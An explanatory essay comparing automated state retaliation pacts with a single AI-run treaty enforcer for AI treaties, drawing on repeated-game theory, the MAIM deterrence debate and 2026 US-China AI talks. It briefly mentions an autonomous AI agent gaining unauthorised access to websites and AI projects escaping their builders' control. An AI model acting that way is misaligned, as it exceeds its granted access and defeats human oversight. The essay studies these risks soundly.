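# Automated retaliation pacts between states compared with a single treaty enforcer

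## The two designs and the terms needed to compare them

Each party to a treaty that limits a dangerous technology gains when the others comply, but may gain more by cheating while they do. Courts and police enforce contracts within a country, but states have to detect and punish treaty breaches themselves or set up a body to do it for them. Some recent proposals and scenarios give much of this work to AI systems, mostly for treaties about AI itself, where a forbidden project might be finished before a committee of diplomats could meet.

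The two designs are opposite extremes of automated treaty enforcement. A *retaliation pact* is a treaty in which each state's own automated system detects, judges and punishes breaches by the others. A *single enforcer* is one body, run wholly or largely by AI, to which the parties give the power to judge and punish breaches. No states are publicly known to run a system of either kind, so a comparison has to rely on theorems about simplified games, some experiments, the record of older institutions that did parts of the work with human staff, and, beyond these, conjecture.

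A *breach* is an act that the treaty forbids, whether or not anyone detects it. A *sanction* is any harm or loss that a party or an enforcer imposes in response to a breach. Sanctions range in severity from suspending one's own obligations to sabotage and force.

### Four jobs

Enforcement consists of four jobs, and the two designs give them to different hands.

| Job | Retaliation pact | Single enforcer |
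|---|---|---|
| Observing what the parties do | Each state's system watches the others, mostly from outside, with that state's own sensors and intelligence | The enforcer watches everyone, through the inspections, meters and records that the treaty opens to it |
| Judging whether it amounts to a breach | Each state's system judges separately, and two systems may disagree | The enforcer judges once, for all parties |
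| Deciding on a sanction | Each state's system picks from rules that its own government set | The enforcer picks from rules that the parties wrote together |
| Carrying the sanction out | Each state acts with its own means | The enforcer acts with whatever means the parties have put in its hands |

In both designs, governments write the rules, decide how much evidence is enough, and can in principle switch the system off. It is an open question whether a person must approve a sanction after a violation has been found. A treaty can also combine the designs, for example by having one common judge rule on violations while each state imposes its own sanctions.

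### An undeclared training run

Suppose states A, B and C have agreed to declare every AI training run above a certain size. (A training run is the computation that produces an AI model; a large one uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.) In January, A starts a run above that size without declaring it. The treaty's register lists the data centre as a weather-forecasting site.

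Under a retaliation pact, B's system detects an unusual load on the local power grid and, in satellite images, more waste heat than weather forecasting would explain. By April it puts the probability of a breach at 93 per cent. B's government has set the threshold for action at 90, so the system applies the mildest sanction on its schedule, and B stops declaring its own runs to A. If A's run continues, the next sanctions are a cut in chip supplies and then a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling. C's system, which has different evidence, estimates the probability at 70 per cent and does nothing. The *detection lag*, L, is the number of rounds between the start of a breach and the start of the sanction. Here the lag runs from January to April, so L is 3 if a round lasts a month.

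A's system now registers that B has stopped declaring its runs, which from A's side looks exactly like a breach. Unless the pact gives A's system some way to recognise a lawful sanction, it will classify B as in breach and start its own schedule of sanctions. C can easily be drawn in too, because its system never found A in breach and may record B as the first offender. *Contagion* is the spread of non-cooperation from one breach, or one error, to parties that had no part in it.

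A single enforcer would handle the same run differently. It has meters inside the data centre, so it may notice the run within days. It asks A for an explanation, hears the weather story, demands the computing logs and rules that A is in breach. B and C receive the same ruling at the same time, so neither has to work out what the other believes. The fourth job is harder, because an enforcer has no chip factories or army unless the parties gave it some. To act alone, it needs leverage over A that it acquired beforehand, perhaps a large deposit or a digital key without which A's chips stop working. Without such leverage, it must ask B and C to act, and the bottom row of the table then looks much as it does for a retaliation pact.

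Now suppose that A really was forecasting the weather. A finding of breach against a state that complied, as A did here, is a *false alarm*. Under the pact, B has punished an innocent state, but C's doubts remain visible as a second opinion. Under the single enforcer, everyone acts on the same mistake, and A's only remedy is whatever appeal the treaty provides. The opposite error is a *missed breach*, a real breach that the monitoring system does not report. The pact seems to be safer here, provided that B's and C's systems fail separately, because A then has to fool both. If B and C run copies of one AI model, a single trick may work on both. A flaw shared by several monitors or AI copies, so that they all err together, is a *common fault*.

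The example probably makes observing look easier than it is. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers on the contest to build AI that matches people across most kinds of work, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has visible plants that serve a narrow purpose, whereas military and civilian AI are entangled and often do the same thing. A verifier would therefore have to look into a state's military and economic secrets. B's system, which observes from outside, may gather too little information to judge, while the enforcer needs access that A may never grant. Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that, instead of controlling AI itself, would enforce marks, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, that let outsiders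 tell military systems from civilian ones.

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, discusses punishment as a way to deter attacks on AI projects. He points out that the threat of retaliation loses force when the attack is covert, because the victim may not know whom to blame. A retaliation pact that relies on sabotage has the reverse problem. If A's cooling fails and A cannot tell whether the cause was a sanction, an accident or plain aggression, A learns nothing from the failure about the penalty for undeclared runs.

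### The game

A small game makes the comparison more exact. In every round, two states, A and B, each either comply or breach. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B complies | B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaches** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The figures are conventional and do not measure anything about a real treaty. Only their order matters in a single round, but their sizes also matter when the game repeats.

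In a single round, if B complies, A gets 3 by complying and 5 by breaching. If B breaches, A gets 0 by complying and 1 by breaching. So A does better to breach whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both breach and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had complied. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promising beforehand to comply doesn't change this, because each side still does better by breaking the promise.

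Repeated interaction changes a state's incentives, because a state that breaches the treaty today can lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. If that prospect is enough to deter breaches, the treaty is a *self-enforcing agreement*, meaning that each party prefers to keep it, given how the others will respond, even without an outside power to compel them. Retaliation pacts aim to achieve this by making each state's next move depend on the other's last one, without changing the numbers in the table.

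If a single enforcer reliably takes more than 2 points from a lone breacher, the breacher's payoff falls from 5 to below 3, and complying is the better choice even in a single round. But sovereign states can also leave the enforcer's treaty, so they still face a repeated game over membership, in which each must keep preferring to stay.

How heavily tomorrow weighs depends on the *discount factor*, a number δ between 0 and 1 that says how much a state values the next round relative to the present one. A payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 3δ today, the same payoff a round later is worth 3δ², and so on. Endless mutual compliance therefore has a present value of

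3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ),

and endless mutual breach has a value of 1 / (1 − δ). At δ = 0.9 these come to 30 and 10.

A state considering cheating must weigh a gain of 2 points now (5 instead of 3) against its losses from the next round on. If its breach would end cooperation for good, it loses 2 points in every later round, with a present value of 2δ / (1 − δ). This loss is 18 at δ = 0.9, which outweighs the gain from cheating, but only about 0.86 at δ = 0.3, which does not.

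δ depends partly on impatience, such as that of a government facing an election, and partly on the chance that the treaty will survive. A state that values next year at 0.95 of this year, and gives the treaty a 90 per cent chance of lasting until then, has a δ of about 0.86. δ also depends on the length of a round, since a δ of 0.9 per year is about 0.991 per month. This is one reason fast detection matters so much in the theory. If the other side can respond within a month, a cheater risks nearly the full value of future cooperation for one month's gain.

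Cooperation in this game depends on two assumptions. The first is that there is no last round that both sides can foresee. If there were, each would breach in that round because the other could not retaliate later. Knowing this, each would breach in the round before, and so on back to the first round. The second assumption is that a victim survives to retaliate. The table does not describe the position of a government that expects one successful AI project to settle the contest for good. For such a government, the 5 should be far larger, or the later rounds may never come.

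The table also treats the two states as equals. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites the view of Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, that the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Two such states would fill in the table with different numbers. They might also be wrong about those numbers, and Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right.

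### Where the ideas come from

The retaliation pact has its origins in the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence rested on each side's ability to strike back, and the arms treaties of the period borrowed some of that logic. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, for example, had no court. The United States and the Soviet Union each checked the other with their own satellites and other "national technical means", and either could leave on six months' notice, as the United States did in 2002. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a deterrence proposal from 2025, is a similar idea in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Related work on Treaty-Following AI concerns AI agents that act for a state only within the terms of a treaty.

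Proposals for a single enforcer go back to plans for international control of atomic energy, above all the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to create an international authority whose punishments no country could veto. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* describes the purest AI version, a fictional system called Consensus-1 that American and Chinese AIs design together to police a treaty between their countries.

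### US-China talks as of late November 2026

Actual diplomacy is far from both designs. On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), an AFP report, the White House said the dialogue was for exchanging views on "risks and benefits". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the Chinese State Council's text next to the American one. The main difference is that the American text uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI".

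The channel would do part of the first job, observing, by having each government warn the other about its own serious incidents. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents at home, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. He thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country. The arrangement does not yet include the other three jobs. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) observed that public statements do not cover who would staff the channel or what happens after an alert.

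In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, put the next session on 27 November. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had chaired the first in September. No public account of the November session is known.

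Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC of an understanding between them that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The evidence is thin. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks contained it, and the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) has Xi speaking only in general terms of keeping AI under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*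 asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. It also recalls a narrower precedent from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

If the two governments held to it, the understanding would limit the most violent responses in a retaliation pact. A system that attacked a rival's data centre with no person involved might well count as launching a major military operation, while one that only suspended its own state's declarations would not.

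The prospects for a single enforcer look worse. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). That position is more favorable to common institutions, but the ministry does not mention giving one of them the power to punish. McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

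The United States and China each still have their own ways to put pressure on the other. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, and Beijing objected. A retaliation pact could use controls like these as a middle step in its schedule of responses. At present the controls are part of a rivalry and don't punish a breach, since there is no AI treaty to enforce.

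## How the threat of retaliation keeps a treaty without an enforcer

### How late a sanction can come

In the treaty game, each state gets 3 per round if both comply and 1 if both breach, while a state that breaches alone gets 5. Under a rule that game theorists call a *grim trigger*, A and B both comply until one of them detects a breach, and then both breach forever. No rule that uses only the moves in the table can punish a state more harshly, since a state can always get at least 1 per round by breaching.

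If the detection lag is L, A can collect 5 points in each of L rounds before B responds, and gets 1 in every round after that. The present value of cheating is then

[5(1 − δ^L) + δ^L] / (1 − δ).

Endless compliance is worth 3 / (1 − δ). So A prefers to comply if 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ^L, which rearranges to

δ^L ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is A's extra gain per round before B responds, and the denominator is how far A's payoff falls once B responds. If B responds after one round, the condition is δ ≥ 0.5. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold. In their game, the grim trigger starts to work at 0.5, and below that the players can only breach in every round.

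States must be more patient when the lag is longer. At δ = 0.9, δ^6 is about 0.53 and δ^7 is about 0.48, so the treaty holds with a lag of six rounds but not seven.

| Discount factor δ | Longest lag at which compliance still pays |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 round |
| 0.8 | 3 rounds |
| 0.9 | 6 rounds |
| 0.95 | 13 rounds |
| 0.99 | 68 rounds |

Since δ^L is the weight that a state gives today to a payoff L rounds away, the condition means that the sanction must start before future payoffs lose half their weight. This threshold of 0.5 depends on the payoffs. If a lone breach yielded 9 instead of 5, the threshold would rise to 0.75, and at δ = 0.9 the treaty could withstand a lag of only two rounds. Harsher sanctions lower the threshold, so in theory a severe sanction can make up for a slow one. If B could use means outside the payoff table, such as cutting off chip supplies, to push A down to −3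 per round, the threshold would fall to 0.25 and the treaty could withstand a lag of 13 rounds.

The lag L is the time B takes to detect the breach plus the time it takes to respond. Automation shortens the response time. Suppose B needs five rounds to detect an undeclared training run, and its government then spends three more consulting ministers and allies. The lag is eight rounds, and at δ = 0.9 A does better to cheat. If a machine responds at once, the lag drops to five rounds and A does better to comply. But if detection alone takes seven rounds, A does better to cheat even when the response is immediate.

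Whether automation also shortens detection depends on what evidence B can collect. AI can sort satellite images faster than analysts can, but it can't get readings from a meter if A refused to let anyone install one, and A has a strong reason to hide the run. In the example of the disguised weather station, gathering evidence took up nearly all of the three-month lag, so automated retaliation would have saved B a few days or weeks at most.

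### Punishments that end

The grim trigger throws away the whole treaty after one breach, and would do so after one false alarm as well. A milder rule is to breach for k rounds and then return to compliance. If B responds after one round, A gains 2 by cheating and loses 2 in each round of punishment. Compliance then pays if

δ + δ² + … + δ^k ≥ 1.

At δ = 0.9, A loses 1.8 in present value from one round of mutual breach, slightly less than it gained from its own breach. Over two rounds it loses 3.42, which is enough to deter it. A less patient state needs a longer punishment. At δ = 0.6, it loses only 1.92 over two rounds, so a third is needed to deter it.

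The punishment needed to deter a breach grows sharply with the detection lag. With a lag of three rounds at δ = 0.9, A gains 5.42 before B responds, and it takes five rounds of mutual breach to outweigh that gain. With a lag of six rounds, it takes 21. A pact with slow monitoring may therefore still deter, but only by threatening a suspension so long that it is practically the same as ending the treaty.

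### Why the punisher must want to punish

In these examples B loses nothing by punishing A, because B does better to breach once A is going to breach anyway. Many real sanctions also harm the state that imposes them. If B stops selling chips to A, B's own chip makers lose a customer, and if B sabotages a data centre, it risks a wider conflict. A has little reason to fear a threat that B would rather not carry out once A has breached.

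Game theorists rule out empty threats by requiring *subgame perfection*. A set of strategies meets this test if, at every point in the game, including points that would arise only after a breach, no player could gain by departing from its own strategy while the others keep to theirs. A threat that B would abandon after a breach fails the test, even if A complies and B never has to act on it.

One way to make B punish A is to threaten B with punishment if it doesn't, to threaten A if A then fails to punish B, and so on without end. Fudenberg and Maskin explain that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately Ariel Rubinstein, had shown that this chain of threats works for players who value the distant future as much as the present. It can fail when players discount the future. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a game in which the punisher loses 2 points a round while holding the offender to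 0. Because punishing hurts more than being punished, the threat against the punisher has to be stronger than the threat against the original offender, and the next has to be stronger again. Each step requires a discount factor δ closer to 1, and no δ below 1 is high enough for every step. Longer punishments don't help enough, because players barely care about distant rounds.

Their own solution for two players is simpler. If either player breaks the agreement, each holds the other to the lowest payoff it can impose for a fixed number of rounds, and then both go back to cooperating. If either fails to carry out the punishment, the count starts again. Both players therefore want to complete the punishment, because cooperation resumes only when it ends.

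With three or more players, those who punished also get a small reward afterwards, in the form of slightly better terms than before. This is possible only if the players' payoffs can move separately. Fudenberg and Maskin give a three-player game in which everyone always receives the same payoff. The worst payoff in that game is 0, but no equilibrium can hold the average below 1/4, because nobody can hurt an offender without hurting everyone equally. Three states that all depend on one supply chain could find themselves in a similar position if the treaty's main sanction were to disrupt it. (Whether each would leave the punishing to the others is a separate problem, which belongs to the question of who holds power under a pact.)

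Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, treats a strategy as a rule with an initial path, which the players follow as long as no one deviates, and a punishment for any departure from that path or from an earlier punishment. In a *simple penal code*, each player has one punishment, which is the same whatever that player did and whatever happened before. As Fudenberg and Maskin summarise Abreu's result, if any set of strategies can sustain an outcome, so can a simple penal code that answers every deviation with the equilibrium that is worst for the deviator.

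A retaliation pact could copy much of this. The treaty would contain a schedule of sanctions for each state and would also list as breaches failing to impose a sanction that is due and retaliating against a sanction that the treaty permits. In the example of the undeclared run, A's system treated B's suspension of its declarations as a breach and began to retaliate. A penal code would have required B to suspend them, and A's response would have restarted A's own punishment. This works only if A's system treats A as having breached the treaty first.

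The severity of an optimal code is harder to apply to real treaties. A small offence triggers the worst equilibrium, just as a large one does. This does no harm in the model only because the players observe each other perfectly and never punish by mistake.

### The temptation to forgive

A punishment can be subgame perfect and still be hard to believe. Suppose A has cheated once under the grim trigger and δ is 0.9. If both states carry out the threat, each can expect 10 points in present value. If they return to complying instead, each can expect 30. A will propose returning to compliance, and B gains 20 points by agreeing. But if A expects B to agree, the threat does not deter A from cheating.

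Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, start from this objection. Subgame perfection requires only that neither party wants to abandon the punishment alone, but together they would abandon it. Farrell and Maskin therefore look for *weakly renegotiation-proof* agreements, in which the parties never reach a point, even after a breach, where both would be better off moving to another point of the same agreement. A punishment that hurts both parties fails this test because both would prefer to go back to the beginning.

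In the prisoner's dilemma, the victim will be willing to punish if it gains from the punishment. After A cheats, A complies for one round while B breaches, so A gets 0 and B gets 5. Then both comply again. At δ = 0.9, the 3 points A misses are worth 2.7 in present value, which is more than the 2 it gained by cheating. One round of this penance therefore deters cheating, whereas one round of mutual breach does not. B has no reason to forgive A, because punishing is worth 32 points in present value and returning straight to compliance is worth 30. A also does better by accepting the penance, which is worth 27, than by breaching again for 1 point and starting the penance a round later, which is worth 25.3.

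Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, credit Eric van Damme with showing that cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can be sustained at the same discount factors with or without renegotiation, so ruling out forgiveness does not make cooperation harder in this game. In other games, renegotiation can limit or prevent cooperation. Farrell and Maskin find that when two firms compete by undercutting each other's prices, an agreement to share the full monopoly profit is renegotiation-proof only if each firm gets at least about 32 per cent of it. In a variant of stone, paper, scissors, no cooperation survives renegotiation. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, later found a mistaken step in one of the proofs and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions.

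For an AI treaty, penance would mean that A shuts down its secret run and keeps to every limit while B is legally allowed to exceed them for a time. B would understandably insist on this, but A's government might refuse, particularly if it thinks a few months of extra training would give B a permanent lead. The model, however, assumes that A's loss ends when the penance does.

### What the folk theorem guarantees

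These constructions belong to a family of results called the *folk theorem*, because game theorists knew a version of it before anyone published one. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that if two players are patient enough, any pair of average payoffs possible in the game can result from a subgame-perfect equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the other could hold it down to. The same holds for three or more players if their payoffs can vary independently.

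In the treaty game, B can limit A's payoff to 1 but no lower. Mutual compliance gives each state 3, so the threat of retaliation can sustain it. This is the basic theoretical case for a retaliation pact. States can keep a treaty that each would break if the game were played only once, without a court or a world police to enforce it.

Many other arrangements are also self-enforcing if the states are patient enough. For example, A could comply in every round while B breaches in every third one, giving average payoffs of 2 for A and about 3.67 for B. Both states breaching for ever is an equilibrium at any level of patience. Benoît and Krishna (1996), who brought together the various folk theorems, describe the set of equilibrium outcomes as "essentially unrestricted". The theorem doesn't determine which of them will occur. Much of the point of a written treaty without an enforcer may be to pick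 one equilibrium and make clear to each party what the others will treat as a breach.

The theory is also difficult to check against events. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, showed that perfect equilibrium puts virtually no restriction on what an observer could see over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game. Ten years of compliance would be consistent with an equilibrium, and so would ten years of breaches if cooperation were due to start in the eleventh. The theorem's condition that states be "patient enough" is a further difficulty. According to *Nash and perfect equilibria of discounted repeated games*, for any fixed δ below 1 there are typically payoffs that the theorem allows as δ approaches 1 but that no equilibrium achieves.

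Cooperation can survive even in a game with a known last round. Fudenberg and Maskin give each player a small chance of being "crazy", meaning that it follows a fixed rule of retaliation even when doing so is against its interest. Rational players then have reason to cooperate until late in a long game. But nearly any outcome is again possible, depending on the kind of craziness assumed. A machine that its government can't stop might provide that small chance, depending on how binding its code is.

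### Breaches that end the game

The results so far assume that B can still respond after it discovers the breach, but B may be unable to if A's secret project succeeds.

Suppose that a breach succeeds with probability p and gives A lasting dominance, worth 5 in every round for ever. If it fails, B retaliates and A gets 1 for ever. The value of cheating is

[5p + 1(1 − p)] / (1 − δ) = (1 + 4p) / (1 − δ).

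Compliance is still worth 3 / (1 − δ). The factor 1 / (1 − δ) appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, so A complies only if p is at most one half. If p is higher, A does better by cheating, however patient it is. At p = 0.6 and δ = 0.9, cheating is worth 34 and complying 30. At δ = 0.99, the figures are 340 and 300. A more patient state gains more from cheating because it also gives more weight to the later years of its own dominance.

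The threshold depends on A's payoffs from success and failure. If lasting dominance were worth 21 per round instead of 5, A would cheat at any chance of success above 0.1. If the prize stayed at 5 but failure left A with F per round instead of 1, the threshold would be (3 − F) / (5 − F). If severe sanctions or the loss of control over its own AI lowered F to −5, A would need a chance of success above 0.8.

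Much of the dispute about an AI race is about these quantities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the prize for building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first is smaller than those who favour racing suppose. Dominance may require a long lead, and rivals can close the gap by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. Most AI companies are thought to reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, on which only level five keeps out a determined state. The paper also argues that the faster a state races, the likelier it is to lose control of what it builds. In a rough payoff table, with numbers that are illustrative rather than measured, it lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as when nobody races. Racing is then no longer always the better choice, because a state gains nothing by racing if its rival does not.

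James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A first strike would have to disable nearly every weapon without a realistic rehearsal, against an opponent that can use decoys, move its forces unpredictably and disconnect its systems from outside networks. If he is right, there may be no breach that would leave the other side unable to retaliate. But governments would act on their own estimates, and Miles Brundage warns in the same volume that a state may feel it has to strike first if it thinks its deterrent is about to become useless.

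### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes an answer to breaches of this kind. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper argues that a rival's project to build one threatens a state's survival whether it succeeds and makes the rival dominant or goes wrong and produces an AI that nobody controls. Other powers would therefore disable the project before it was complete. Each state can foresee this, so none should try. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

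MAIM is not quite a retaliation pact, because it requires neither a treaty nor automated decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues think it already describes the great powers' position. It is still a useful test because it relies on threats between states when ordinary retaliation would come too late.

The threatened actions escalate in stages. A state begins with espionage and moves on to covert sabotage, in which bribed or blackmailed insiders tamper with training data or hackers quietly spoil a training run. Next come open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a project can't easily escape these threats. Building a large data centre underground might take three to five times as long as usual and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and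 the project would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

Proponents of the standoff think states must work to maintain it. They want states to explain the escalation ladder to each other, put data centres far from cities, keep AI chips away from terrorists and small rogue states, and open sites to inspection so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake. They also want states to refrain from fortifying their projects, on the model of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, under which the two superpowers agreed to stay vulnerable to each other.

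MAIM works mainly by lowering p, the chance that a breach succeeds. The condition on δ^L hardly matters, because sabotage has to arrive before the project is finished, and the states' patience is of no use if it comes late. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) make the same distinction, saying that nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation while MAIM relies on pre-emption. They add that MAIM therefore doesn't require the victim to know who attacked. That may be true for stopping a project, but they suggest elsewhere in the reply that sabotage is also meant as a warning, and a warning works only if the target recognises it.

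#### The conditions that MIRI finds unmet

The most systematic criticism is *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours stopping the development of superintelligence. It draws seven conditions for deterrence from the literature. There must be a red line that a state has to cross to commit the forbidden act, that other states can monitor, and that everyone understands. The threatening state must be able and willing to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must exceed what the other side stands to gain, and the prospect of harm or gain must affect what the other side does.

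MIRI's main objection is to the red line. Hendrycks and colleagues favour the example of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without humans and each generation designs the next. MIRI objects that by then it may be almost too late. The step from permitted automated programming to a forbidden recursion is short, and a state can take it in increments, none of which seems to justify an attack. Even developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and its abilities can grow after training. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge all this from a distance. The proposal is also circular, since states are to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but need the inspections to know when the threat applies.

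MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a project. Developers track a training run closely and can go back to the last good copy of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that the essay's author had seen, American and Chinese players often slowed each other's projects through sabotage but never halted them. The author admits that this is a small sample, and players' choices are at best weak evidence of what governments would do.

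If sabotage only delays a project, the cost condition is also hard to meet. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, who make the related point that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If a failed attempt returns A to the payoff of a complying state, F is 3 in the threshold formula and the threshold is zero, so any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. If the wasted effort lowers F to 2.8, sabotage has to push the chance of success below about 9 per cent. To deter a state whose project has better odds, rivals would have to add a punishment that goes beyond the project, which MIRI regards as far more likely to escalate.

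#### The defenders' replies

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states would have time to act, because most projections have a recursion taking months to years to produce superintelligence. Others expect it to take days or weeks. Nobody has observed such a recursion, so both estimates are conjecture. Even the slower one may not leave enough time, since a state that needs three months to detect an undeclared run has little time left to act in a six-month race.

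They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the power grid, though rivals may have had other reasons to leave it alone. States could begin with vague warnings and make them more precise in talks, or use mild sabotage to warn a rival that it is close to the limit. A government can interpret a vague threat more easily than an automated system can, because the system needs some threshold in its code.

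On the limits of sabotage they concede more. MAIM, they write, can be useful even if it fails to prevent superintelligence. A state that insists on racing would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and by refusing all inspection it would reveal its intentions. They hope to hold off a destabilising project for some years, until states can move to an arrangement with proper verification. As for the danger of escalation, they argue that it comes from the race itself and that a world without MAIM would have it too, with fewer agreed limits. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which funds the magazine that published the reply.)

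*Against racing to AGI* accepts that deterrence might buy time but doubts it would buy much. Chips and algorithms keep improving, and training may one day be possible across many small sites, which would leave no single large data centre to attack. Security will probably improve too, and if it becomes good enough to keep out spies and hackers, missiles will be the only threat left. A state might then fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believes that a rival's most advanced model is inside.

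In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimates in three steps how likely the whole argument is to hold if the United States leads and China does the sabotaging. He sees about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he sees about a 60 per cent chance that China would act on this and delay American development by at least six months. If that happened too, he sees about a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives a roughly 25 per cent chance of all three. The figures are one analyst's judgement, and the steps affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

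The two sides are closer on what would help. MIRI would set the red line earlier, at activities outsiders can see, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres, and accepts that this would delay some benefits of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja say earlier red lines with wider margins are possible once inspections exist. Delaney thinks even a successful standoff would not last without verification, because a state that can't tell whether its rival is complying will be tempted to break out first.

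## What handing retaliation to a machine changes

### A threat that B would rather not carry out

State B may carry out a sanction that also hurts itself if its government expects many later dealings with state A, but not if it expects few. Suppose A gains 2 points by breaching their agreement while B complies, and B can respond by cutting off A's chip supplies, in which case A loses 6 points and B loses 2. Once A has breached, B saves 2 points by not responding. A can predict this, so it breaches. This is the *commitment problem*. B would be better off if it could bind itself in advance to respond, because A would then believe the threat and not breach, and B would never have to carry it out.

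Thomas Schelling, an American economist, put this problem at the centre of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he argued that a bargainer can gain strength by giving up freedom. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, and an enemy who knows this has less hope of driving it off. A bargainer can also give up freedom by delegating. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues describe an agent with an irreversible instruction as a device that commits the player who appointed it (*A commitment folk theorem*, 2010). An automated sanction works in the same way. If B's system will cut off the chips without asking B's government, A compares a gain of 2 with a loss of 6 and complies, and B never loses its 2 points.

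The machine can deter A without being certain to act. If the cut follows a breach with probability q, A expects to lose 6q, which is more than 2 whenever q is above one third. Schelling called this kind of threat one that "leaves something to chance". B's government could therefore keep some power to stop its machine, as long as A thinks the government might not use that power in time.

### The doomsday machine

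In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a strategist who had worked at RAND, described an extreme form of automatic retaliation. His hypothetical doomsday machine is a computer connected to sensors across the United States and to a device that can destroy all human life. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the country, the computer sets off the device. No president has to decide anything, so an attacker can't hope that the president will lose his nerve. Kahn used the machine to work out what people want from a deterrent, and he thought it did very well at being frightening, inexorable and easy to understand. But he opposed building it because nobody could control it, and a single failure of deterrence would kill everyone.

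A machine that retaliates automatically deters only attackers who know about it. It can't stop an attack that has begun, so it helps only by influencing the decision to attack. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet leaders have switched on a doomsday machine but have not yet announced it when an American bomber attacks.

The Soviet Union kept its partly automatic retaliation system, Perimeter, secret. The system entered service in the mid-1980s and could pass launch orders to the missile forces after a strike had killed the leadership, although most accounts say a few officers in a bunker would make the final decision. Perimeter can hardly have deterred the United States while American leaders didn't know about it. But it may have let Soviet leaders wait when a warning of attack was doubtful, since retaliation no longer depended on their survival.

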